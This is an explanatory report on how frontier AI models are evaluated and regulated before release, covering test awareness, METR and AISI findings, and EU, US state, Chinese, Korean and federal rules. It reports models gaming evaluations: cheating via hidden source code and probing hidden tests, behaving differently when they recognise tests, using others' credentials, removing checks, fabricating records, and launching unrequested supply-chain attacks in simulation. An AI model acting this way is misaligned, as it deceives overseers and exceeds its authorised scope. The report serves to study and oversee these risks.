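Test results are also less informative if a model detects that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaves differently as a result. In his 2025 talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn said this had become a practical problem at about that time. He said Claude Sonnet 3.7 had remarked on being in a test in perhaps 1 or 2% of cases, and the highest figure he gave was 20.6%. In June, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that evaluation awareness in Chinese models had risen from almost none to near American levels within months.

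In some tests, models now write much more often that they are being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar moments of real work. The test checked whether a model heeds a warning during a task. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models wrote in their reasoning that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones, which came from anonymised Codex records.

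All six models did worse in the test than outside it, with success rates 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower. This is the opposite of the usual fear, that a model will behave well only while being tested. The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain much of the gap. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, presumably because they treated the genuine warning as a trick.

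Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment to see whether the guesses were the cause. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the right purpose raised its score substantially, and telling it the wrong purpose lowered the score. The study covered only six models and matched test cases to real ones only roughly, but the experiment makes the explanation fairly convincing.

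A small experiment on Anthropic's models suggests the opposite. In November 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two models on a task with a tempting way to cheat, with and without a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a test that Fable 5.2 recognises would make the model look far more honest than it is.

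Readers therefore cannot correct a published score by subtracting a few points, because they do not know whether it is too high or too low. The percentages also exclude cases where a model recognises a test without writing that down. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had more control than its predecessor over what it wrote in its reasoning, so a low rate of recorded test awareness may become less reassuring over time.

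Developers can make tests more realistic, but they have to keep doing so as models improve. OpenAI reported that each generation of models is better at spotting artificial data and inconsistent replies from simulated tools, according to Infobae. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore combined fixed tests with monitoring of real work and adversarial audits, in which AI agents search for faults. These agents caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records.

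### One model, three measurements

A test can also fail because the model finds a way around it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon on software tasks, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, at which the model succeeds half the time. Developers and forecasters use this as a rough measure of how much a model can do alone, which bears on whether it could automate AI research.

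The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it used its interim submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR's result depended heavily on how it counted these attempts.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
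| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR normally counts cheating as a failure because the model has not done the task. This gives the lowest figure, which understates the model's ability if it could have done the task without cheating. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, where METR most needed it.

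METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That was a sensible judgement, but OpenAI had supplied the benchmark scores, so an outside test meant to check the company's view relied partly on the company's own data.

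METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, since OpenAI had caught and reported the incidents. It also warned that a future model with fewer recorded incidents might be more worrying, because training could have taught the model to avoid detection. By that reasoning, a fall in recorded cheating is reassuring only if the evaluators can show that they would still have caught any cheating that occurred.

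### A laboratory trial with novices

Tests on a computer can show what a model knows about biology, but not whether a beginner could use that knowledge in a laboratory. In mid-2025, researchers tested this in a randomised trial with 153 novices, some of whom had help from AI models while the others had only the internet. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory work, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

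This is strong evidence in one respect, because researchers randomly assigned people to the groups and measured what they did, but it falls far short of proving that the models were harmless. The success rates correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. A rough 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from nine percentage points worse to six points better, so the trial could have missed a near doubling of the success rate. The researchers would have needed about 1,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 10%.

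The trial used models from mid-2025, and the researchers published the results in February 2026. OpenAI had begun releasing its newer GPT-5 series in August 2025. The trial is therefore little evidence against Anthropic's later finding that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached the company's CB-1 threshold.

A developer that ran such a trial for every release would have to wait months each time. It might be better to run one occasionally, use the quicker tests on the same models, and see which of those tests best predict how well novices do in the laboratory.

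### What outside evaluators can see

Independent evaluators are meant to offset a developer's interest in passing its own model, but they usually have less to work with than the developer's staff. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information that they may be unable to check, and only days for work that needs weeks. The private evaluator Apollo Research and a British government institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

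A short deadline mainly causes evaluators to miss dangers, because they need time to design tests for a new model, find mistakes in those tests and run them again. Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access to give phrases like "independently tested" a clearer meaning.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
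| AL2 | Also see some of the model's internal workings | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | Examine all the internal workings and retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step change, or a release that depends on the result |

An evaluator with fuller access could leak trade secrets or details of how to defeat the safeguards, and the developer's staff have to spend time supervising. Charnock and colleagues thought companies could manage most of these problems with methods that auditors in other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and secure document rooms.

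For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had access to the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR reported that this review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on confidential information, and METR warned readers not to treat the work as formal oversight. METR had evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under the same terms.

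Some questions cannot be answered from outside a company. METR pointed out that checking whether models are simply getting better at evading a company's monitors requires deep access to its internal systems. The agreements that OpenAI made with four evaluators in November 2026 provide some of this access. Transluce, a research organisation, will send staff to OpenAI for six weeks to examine how well the company's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo will have six people there for four months, looking for signs that models have covertly worked against their developers and examining whether OpenAI would notice.

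*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator thezvi, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

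## What must be filed before release under the laws now in force?

In early 2025, developers of frontier models could still publish a system card late or not at all. Several governments have since made such documents compulsory for the largest developers. The European Union's duties began to apply in August 2025, and California's and South Korea's in January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed laws that take effect later. Since 2023, China has required companies to file before offering chatbots to the public. Of the six jurisdictions, only China normally requires official approval before a release.

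Many countries have much less in place. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 31, 2026. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for controlling how AI is deployed, or for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Notification in the European Union

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the risk that the most advanced models could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Commission is reviewing this threshold.

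The first filing is a notification to the European Commission. Under the Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must file it within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. A company that has already booked the computers knows before training starts that it will meet the threshold, so the notification can arrive months before release. The notification only has to show that the model meets the threshold, so the Commission learns that a powerful model is coming but not whether it is safe.

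The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission is not persuaded, the duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model itself, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. It must publish a list of models with systemic risk.

RGPD's *Article 55* sets out the main duties. Developers must test the model, including by attacking it, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. The article does not require anyone to decide before release that the remaining risk is acceptable.

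That decision appears in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document written by independent experts, which the Commission and the member states have accepted as an adequate way to comply. A developer that does not follow the Code must show the Commission that it complies with Article 55 by other adequate means. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

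Internal use can also bring a model under the Act. Companies that use a model purely for internal processes are usually exempt, unless it is a model with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). This rule concerns models built into systems that are sold or put into service in the EU, so it is less clear what the Act requires of a developer when only its staff in San Francisco use the model.

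### The Model Report

Developers that sign the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) agree to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They then judge whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. They must include a safety margin because tests may understate the model's abilities, the model may improve later and people may get round the safeguards. They may proceed with developing, selling or using the model only if they find these risks acceptable.

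They report this decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, in a Model Report. It contains:

- a description of the model, how the developer made it and how people are likely to use it;
- a detailed justification for accepting the risk, the conditions under which that justification would fail, and an account of how the decision was made;
- all the test results needed to understand the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
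- the safeguards and their limitations;
- any available reports from outside evaluators, or the reason for not using any;
- plans for developing the model over the next six months.

The second item would fill some of the gaps in OpenAI's posts about GPT-6 Astra, which gave the reasons for release but did not identify who had accepted the risk. But a Model Report need not be signed or name the person who made the decision. It only needs the approvals that the company's own procedures require. The conditions for failure may be the most useful part, because they give officials something specific to watch for after launch.

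The timing is much less demanding. A company must finalise its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release, then give it to the AI Office within five business days. The Model Report is due only by the time the model goes on the market. It can be up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith and receives an interim report without delay. The interim report must justify the release but need not include the full test results, so the public may use a model for three weeks before officials see them.

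The public sees less, because developers publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial details. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, nevertheless judged that the chapter went far beyond current industry practice and could meaningfully improve safety if developers adopted it widely.

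Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model, and under the European Commission's *Article 93* it can request that a developer add safeguards or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer does not comply, Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reported that the Commission has also consulted on detailed procedures for evaluations and fines.

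The developer does not have to wait for a reply to its Model Report, so the Commission is likely to use these powers after release, when it is too late to recall open weights.

### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor". The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning, and places extra duties on "large" developers, whose revenue together with their affiliates' exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

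Before or at the moment of release, every developer of such a model must publish a transparency report on its website. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the basic report includes the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and how much outsiders took part. Catastrophic risk means a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, through weapons, crimes committed without meaningful human oversight or a model escaping control. A system card can serve as the report.

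A large developer could no longer do what Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and publish this information late for a covered model. But the developer describes in its own framework when a modified version has changed enough to need a new report, so it keeps some of the discretion that OpenAI used with GPT-4.1.

Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how they define dangerous capabilities, how they apply safeguards, and how they review both when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. The law does not set the capability thresholds or the acceptable level of risk.

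"Deploy" in this law means making a model available to third parties, so internal use does not trigger a transparency report. Instead, large developers send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and report to the office. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

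The state's Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to file a document, makes a materially false statement or breaks its own framework. The law does not let the office or the Attorney General delay a release.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill the legislature first passed would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed that ban and brought the law close to California's. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations will have to publish frameworks and transparency reports, and large developers will also have to give their ownership and contact details to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Developers will have 72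 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations.

Illinois adopted the same computing threshold in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Most of the law's duties, including transparency reports at release, begin on January 1, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. From then on, large developers will also need a yearly independent third-party audit. The state's emergency agency and Attorney General will receive the full audit, and the public will get a redacted summary.

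The audit will check whether a developer complies with its framework. That could expose a developer that skips its own tests, but a developer that follows a weak framework could still pass. Because audits are yearly, a developer could release several models between audits.

Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* points out that these laws apply to any developer whose covered models are accessible to users in the three states, which in effect means every major frontier developer. It also cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

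### China and South Korea

China regulates the service rather than the model. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) apply to companies that offer generated text, images or other content to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. These duties apply regardless of training compute or revenue, so a start-up's modest chatbot may need a filing that a far more capable model used only for research does not.

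This filing works as an approval process, although it looks like notification on paper. A company submits its assessment to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which can test the service before passing the file to the national office. The company launches the service after the regulator accepts the filing. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until August 31, when it was among the first services approved. The regulator publishes a list of accepted services, which had reached 302 by the end of 2024, but not the assessments.

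The assessment also has a pass mark, which the American and European laws lack. Under a 2024 technical standard, a company draws at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank and must get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. The questions cover 31 kinds of risk, from discrimination to challenges to the state's "core socialist values". Because they mainly test what a service might say, a model could pass easily despite being dangerously good at hacking, or fail only because of its political answers.

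South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Its safety duties cover systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold set by the government, that also meet criteria for how advanced and risky they are. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's life, set up a process for handling safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act does not make submission a condition of release. The minister can investigate violations and order a company to stop or correct them. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

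### The six regimes compared

| Place | What is covered | Main documents | When they are due | Who sees them | Power over the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Models presumed to pose systemic risk above 10^25 operations | Notification; Model Report, for developers that sign the Code | Within two weeks of meeting or expecting to meet the threshold; by release, or up to 15 business days later | The Commission; the public may get summaries | No approval needed, but the Commission can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall |
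| California | Models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Transparency report; summary of risks from internal use | By release; every three months | The public; the state emergency office, in confidence | None, only penalties afterwards |
| New York, from 2027 | Models above 10^26 operations | Transparency report | By release | The public | No approval needed; penalties afterwards |
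| Illinois, mostly from 2028 | Models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Transparency report; outside audit | By release; yearly | The public, but only the state gets the full audit | No approval needed; civil enforcement afterwards |
| China | Public generative AI services that could influence opinion, whatever their size | Security assessment and filing | Before launch | Regulators; the public gets a list of services | Officials can withhold acceptance |
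| South Korea | Systems above 10^26 operations that meet further criteria | Results of risk management | No release deadline in the Act | The science ministry | No approval needed; the minister can order an end to violations |

### One model in three jurisdictions

Suppose a Californian company with $2 billion in annual revenue has signed the EU's Code. On March 1, 2027, it approves a plan for a model that will take 3 × 10^26 operations to train. Its staff start using the model on July 1, and the company releases it to the public in California and the EU on September 1.

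At a steady pace, a 90-day training run would pass the EU threshold on the third day and the Californian one on the thirtieth. The company cannot wait for either day, because both laws take account of the computing power it expects to use. Its main deadlines would be:

- **March 15:** The company notifies the European Commission, two weeks after learning that the model will cross the threshold.
- **April 12:** It finalises its EU safety framework, four weeks after the notification. The AI Office gets access by April 19.
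- **September 1:** It publishes its Californian transparency report, with summaries of its risk assessments, and gives the AI Office its Model Report.
- **September 22:** If the AI Office accepts a delay, this is the last day for the full Model Report. The interim version was due without delay.
- **September 30:** If the company sent California its last quarterly summary on June 30, the next one is due. It is the first to cover staff's use of the new model.

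California's emergency office could therefore receive its first summary of the risks of internal use three months after the company began using the model internally and four weeks after it released the model to the public. The company would also need to have a framework published under California law throughout this period.

The penalties differ even more than the deadlines. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, or 0.05% of the company's revenue. The EU's maximum is 3% of revenue, which would be $60 million.

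In China, the company would not have to file anything unless it offered a service to the public on the mainland. To do so, it would have to pass the security assessment and complete the filing before launch, and comply with China's rules on foreign investment. The model's size would not change the procedure. If the company published the weights instead, a Chinese business that used them for a public chatbot would have to make its own filing.

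### Which laws require a safety determination?

China requires a company to show that its service meets a set standard, and officials can disagree with the company's assessment. But the standard mainly covers content, so a successful filing provides little evidence about the risk of weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

The EU comes closest to requiring a determination about those dangers. Developers that sign the Code must find the risk acceptable before they proceed and must give the AI Office their reasons. The law requires other developers to assess and mitigate the risk and to show that their methods are adequate. South Korea's Act also requires assessment and mitigation, but it sets no test for whether the risk is acceptable for release.

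California, New York and Illinois require developers to disclose what they decided, and the Illinois audits will also check whether developers did what they committed to do. California's SB 53 does not ban the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk or require a signed statement of compliance, both of which were in SB 1047. But it legally binds developers to their own frameworks, so if a framework requires a safety committee to approve each model, skipping the committee is a violation.

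The strength of that commitment depends on how clearly the developer wrote it. For example, OpenAI decided in August 2026 to continue some work on GPT-6 Astra. To win a penalty, the Attorney General would have to show that the Preparedness Framework counts as OpenAI's framework under SB 53, and that the framework's instruction to halt development applied when OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability. OpenAI could contest both points.

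The law also gives companies a reason to avoid setting clear risk limits, because they can be penalized for breaking the limits they set. SaferAI had already found the frameworks weak on defining how much risk a company would accept. The penalties could make those definitions even vaguer unless the state starts to reject frameworks that omit a limit.

### Implementation so far

SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, but there is little public evidence of what it has achieved. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* reports that, early on, the emergency office had not released its official incident reporting system and instead listed contact details on its website. The office's first public report on incidents is due on January 1, 2027, and will contain only anonymised, aggregated information. The quarterly summaries stay confidential,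 so outsiders may never learn whether they have changed any company's behaviour.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) wrote that California still had to decide which companies the policies should cover, how detailed the companies' frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. They also thought the state needed to get better at evaluating models and to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reached the government. One contributor now works at the emergency office and another at Anthropic.

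They said the law relies on companies to manage risk while giving the government power to verify their claims. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The text of the law mostly supports the campaigners. The emergency office reviews incident reports and receives the companies' summaries, but the law does not provide for routine inspections or require outside audits.

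On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed two California laws that regulate who may audit AI companies and create a voluntary class of state-approved verifiers. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains, though an audit may reduce a developer's legal liability. On November 18, the state also recommended legislation on safety standards and continuing oversight of developers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

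*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, is more favourable to disclosure. Bailey argued in October that compulsory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. The pace of change is a good reason not to write today's tests into a statute, but a weaker reason to leave the resulting documents unchecked, since an auditor can check whether a company ran whatever tests it reported.

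## What happens when a government tests a model before release?

In the United States and Britain, government specialists test some frontier models before public release. This testing relies on agreements with developers, because neither country has a national law requiring them to hand over a model or wait for the results. American practice changed sharply in the summer of 2026, when the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models and asked OpenAI to hold back a launch.

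### The Commerce Department's agreements

US government testing began in a Commerce Department office now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2024 the office agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to evaluate their models before and after release. By May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined, and CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, according to *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026).

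In June, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its assessments while they carried out a new executive order. The testing continued, but outsiders lost a source of independent results just as the government was becoming more involved in releases.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up an arrangement with four parts:

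- **A benchmark.** Officials develop classified tests of a model's advanced cyber abilities and choose a threshold.
- **A designation.** The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
- **Access.** A developer that takes part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
- **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government together choose organisations to get the model early, so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

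Press accounts differ on when the 30 days run. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* described previews before a model's release to the public. Under the order's text, the access comes earlier, before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners". The law firm Fenwick noted in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that public release usually follows the partner phase, so the public may wait longer than 30 days.

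Suppose a developer gives the government its model on March 1 and uses the full 30-day period. The developer's partners get the model on March 31. If the public release follows two weeks later, it falls on April 14, 44 days after the government received the model. The order sets no limit on the partner phase and does not specify what happens if officials have not finished after 30 days. An earlier draft allowed them 90 days.

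The order rules out using this arrangement to create a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. It also gives developers no enforceable rights, so a company that thinks the NSA has wrongly designated its model has no remedy under the order.

The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone make a pathogen would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of further gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short to find the risks. It also pointed out that a government store of sensitive details about models would attract attackers.

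Another weakness is that nobody outside the NSA checks its work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no independent expert to catch mistakes.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was finished but gave no details. The White House would not say who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Officials then previewed it to selected technology companies. They generally left out smaller and open-source developers (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it.

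The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and there seems to have been no publication by early December.

It is reasonable to keep test questions and scoring rules secret, because developers could use them to train models to get the desired result, and attackers might learn from them. But these reasons don't justify hiding the whole procedure. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, pointed out that export rules have long included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. The White House could likewise publish the kinds of ability that lead to a review, the time limits and the possible outcomes. Without this information, a developer that was not at the preview can't tell whether to plan for a review.

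### The export controls on Anthropic's models

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received an export control directive covering Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, and sharing it with a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. The directive suspended access for all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), presumably because it could not quickly check who was foreign.

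The government cited national security but gave Anthropic no specifics. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic understood the concern to be a possible way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for certain cyber tasks, including finding software flaws. Anthropic considered the problem narrow.

In late June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, 19 days after the shutdown. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* reported that Anthropic was adding classifiers to block harmful cyber requests and, while refining them, would send some routine coding work to an older model to reduce false alarms.

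Anthropic also made promises about future models. In a letter quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" and to report malicious activity. MeriTalk adds that Anthropic will give the government access to models before release. Gokkoyun's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) quotes a post in which Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The president's order, signed four weeks earlier, had ruled out requiring such approval.

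The Indian Express called this the first major case in which the United States used export control law directly against AI models rather than chips or other hardware. The law fits the danger poorly because it is meant to keep technology from foreigners, and an American criminal could have used the same weakness in the safeguards. Americans also lost access to the models, but only as a side effect of the directive.

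It also worked only because Anthropic ran the models on systems it controlled. Paul, Weiss, another law firm, cautioned that action after release will not always succeed, particularly with open models. The method is disruptive even for a hosted model. De Mooy noted that customers had learned without warning that the government could shut off a supplier they depended on.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

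OpenAI planned to launch GPT-5.6 publicly on June 26. At the government's request, it instead gave the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that the federal government had vetted the partners. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly. The restricted phase lasted about two weeks.

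This time the Commerce Department issued no export control directive. De Mooy found no legal basis for the government's role, only its pressure and the developers' likely judgement that resisting would be worse for them than complying. OpenAI's Sam Altman called the change "bad news" when he announced it. He accepted the need for extensive safety testing but disliked the idea of the government choosing OpenAI's customers.

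Officials do not appear to have published what they tested or found, so outsiders can't tell whether the delay exposed a problem, gave defenders useful time to repair their systems or merely postponed the launch. De Mooy counted roughly 100 organisations with early access by August, chosen by unpublished criteria.

Both episodes took place before the framework was finished, so they are better evidence of what the government was willing to do without one than of how the framework works as designed.

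### Is the system voluntary?

Conner (2026) described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare. He had made the same argument in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress. No single step creates a licence, he argued, but together the steps let the government decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The export controls on Anthropic were also an implicit threat to every other developer, and OpenAI knew about them when officials made their request to it two weeks later.

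The opposing view rests on the text of the order. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) emphasised that the government gained no authority to approve or block a launch. De Mooy agrees that an executive order cannot force companies to hand over their models unless it enforces powers Congress has already granted. A developer could therefore decline the review and release its model without breaking the order.

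On the day Trump signed the order, the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) welcomed the rejection of mandatory licensing. But it warned that secret benchmarks and federal decisions could still become a form of gatekeeping that favours established companies.

Neither episode shows what happens when a developer refuses a government request. OpenAI agreed to wait. The government acted against Anthropic over a possible weakness in its safeguards, and the public accounts do not show that Anthropic had turned down a review. Conner's claim that the directive works as a threat is therefore an inference, but a reasonable one, because a developer that has just seen the government take a competitor's best models offline is unlikely to treat the next request as optional.

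The Defense Department had been in a contract dispute with Anthropic since February and had tried to designate the company a "supply chain risk". Conner conceded that the export controls may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done something similar. But secret rules make it hard to tell a security decision from one motivated by a grudge. He gave the example of an administration that gives one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refuses it to the other.

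The term "licence" may make the system sound more orderly than it is. An applicant for a licence can normally find out what is required, submit evidence and challenge a refusal. The Foundation for American Innovation, which also considered the system de facto licensing, complained that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements. Formally, the developer decides whether to release a model and may choose to wait, but for GPT-5.6, OpenAI waited for permission without a published standard or deadline.

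Government contracts could add to the pressure. Tillipman argued in June that the leading developers already supply the federal government and want more of its business. An agency could score a bidder higher if its model had been through the review, and later make the review a condition of bidding. FedRAMP, the federal programme for checking the security of cloud services, similarly began as guidance, became a practical requirement for selling to agencies and was later written into law. Contractors could also pass a review requirement on to their suppliers, so it might reach developers with no federal contracts.

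This was a forecast. A company could still avoid a contract requirement by giving up federal business, though few of the largest developers are likely to want to.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-6 Astra

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Developers give it access voluntarily. It can tell them what it finds, but it cannot stop a release. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

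On September 28, 2026, AISI reported on a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web covered the result that month in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. AISI gave the model tasks in a fully simulated environment, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, and recorded whether it attacked targets outside the scope of those tasks. Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or services they rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

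OpenAI's own test of unauthorised actions had pointed in the opposite direction.

| | OpenAI's test | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Very hard hacking problems, with a tempting way to cheat | Work in a simulation that also contained targets outside the task |
| What was counted | Attempts to reach forbidden targets | Completed supply-chain attacks that nobody had requested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 6.3% |
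| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

The results don't necessarily contradict each other. AISI counted only completed attacks, so a model could score higher by attempting more attacks, by being better at completing them, or both. Astra was certainly better at completing them. The situations also differed, and a model may stay within its limits in one kind of task but not in another. But the results differ enough to undermine OpenAI's general claim that Astra stays within its authorised scope.

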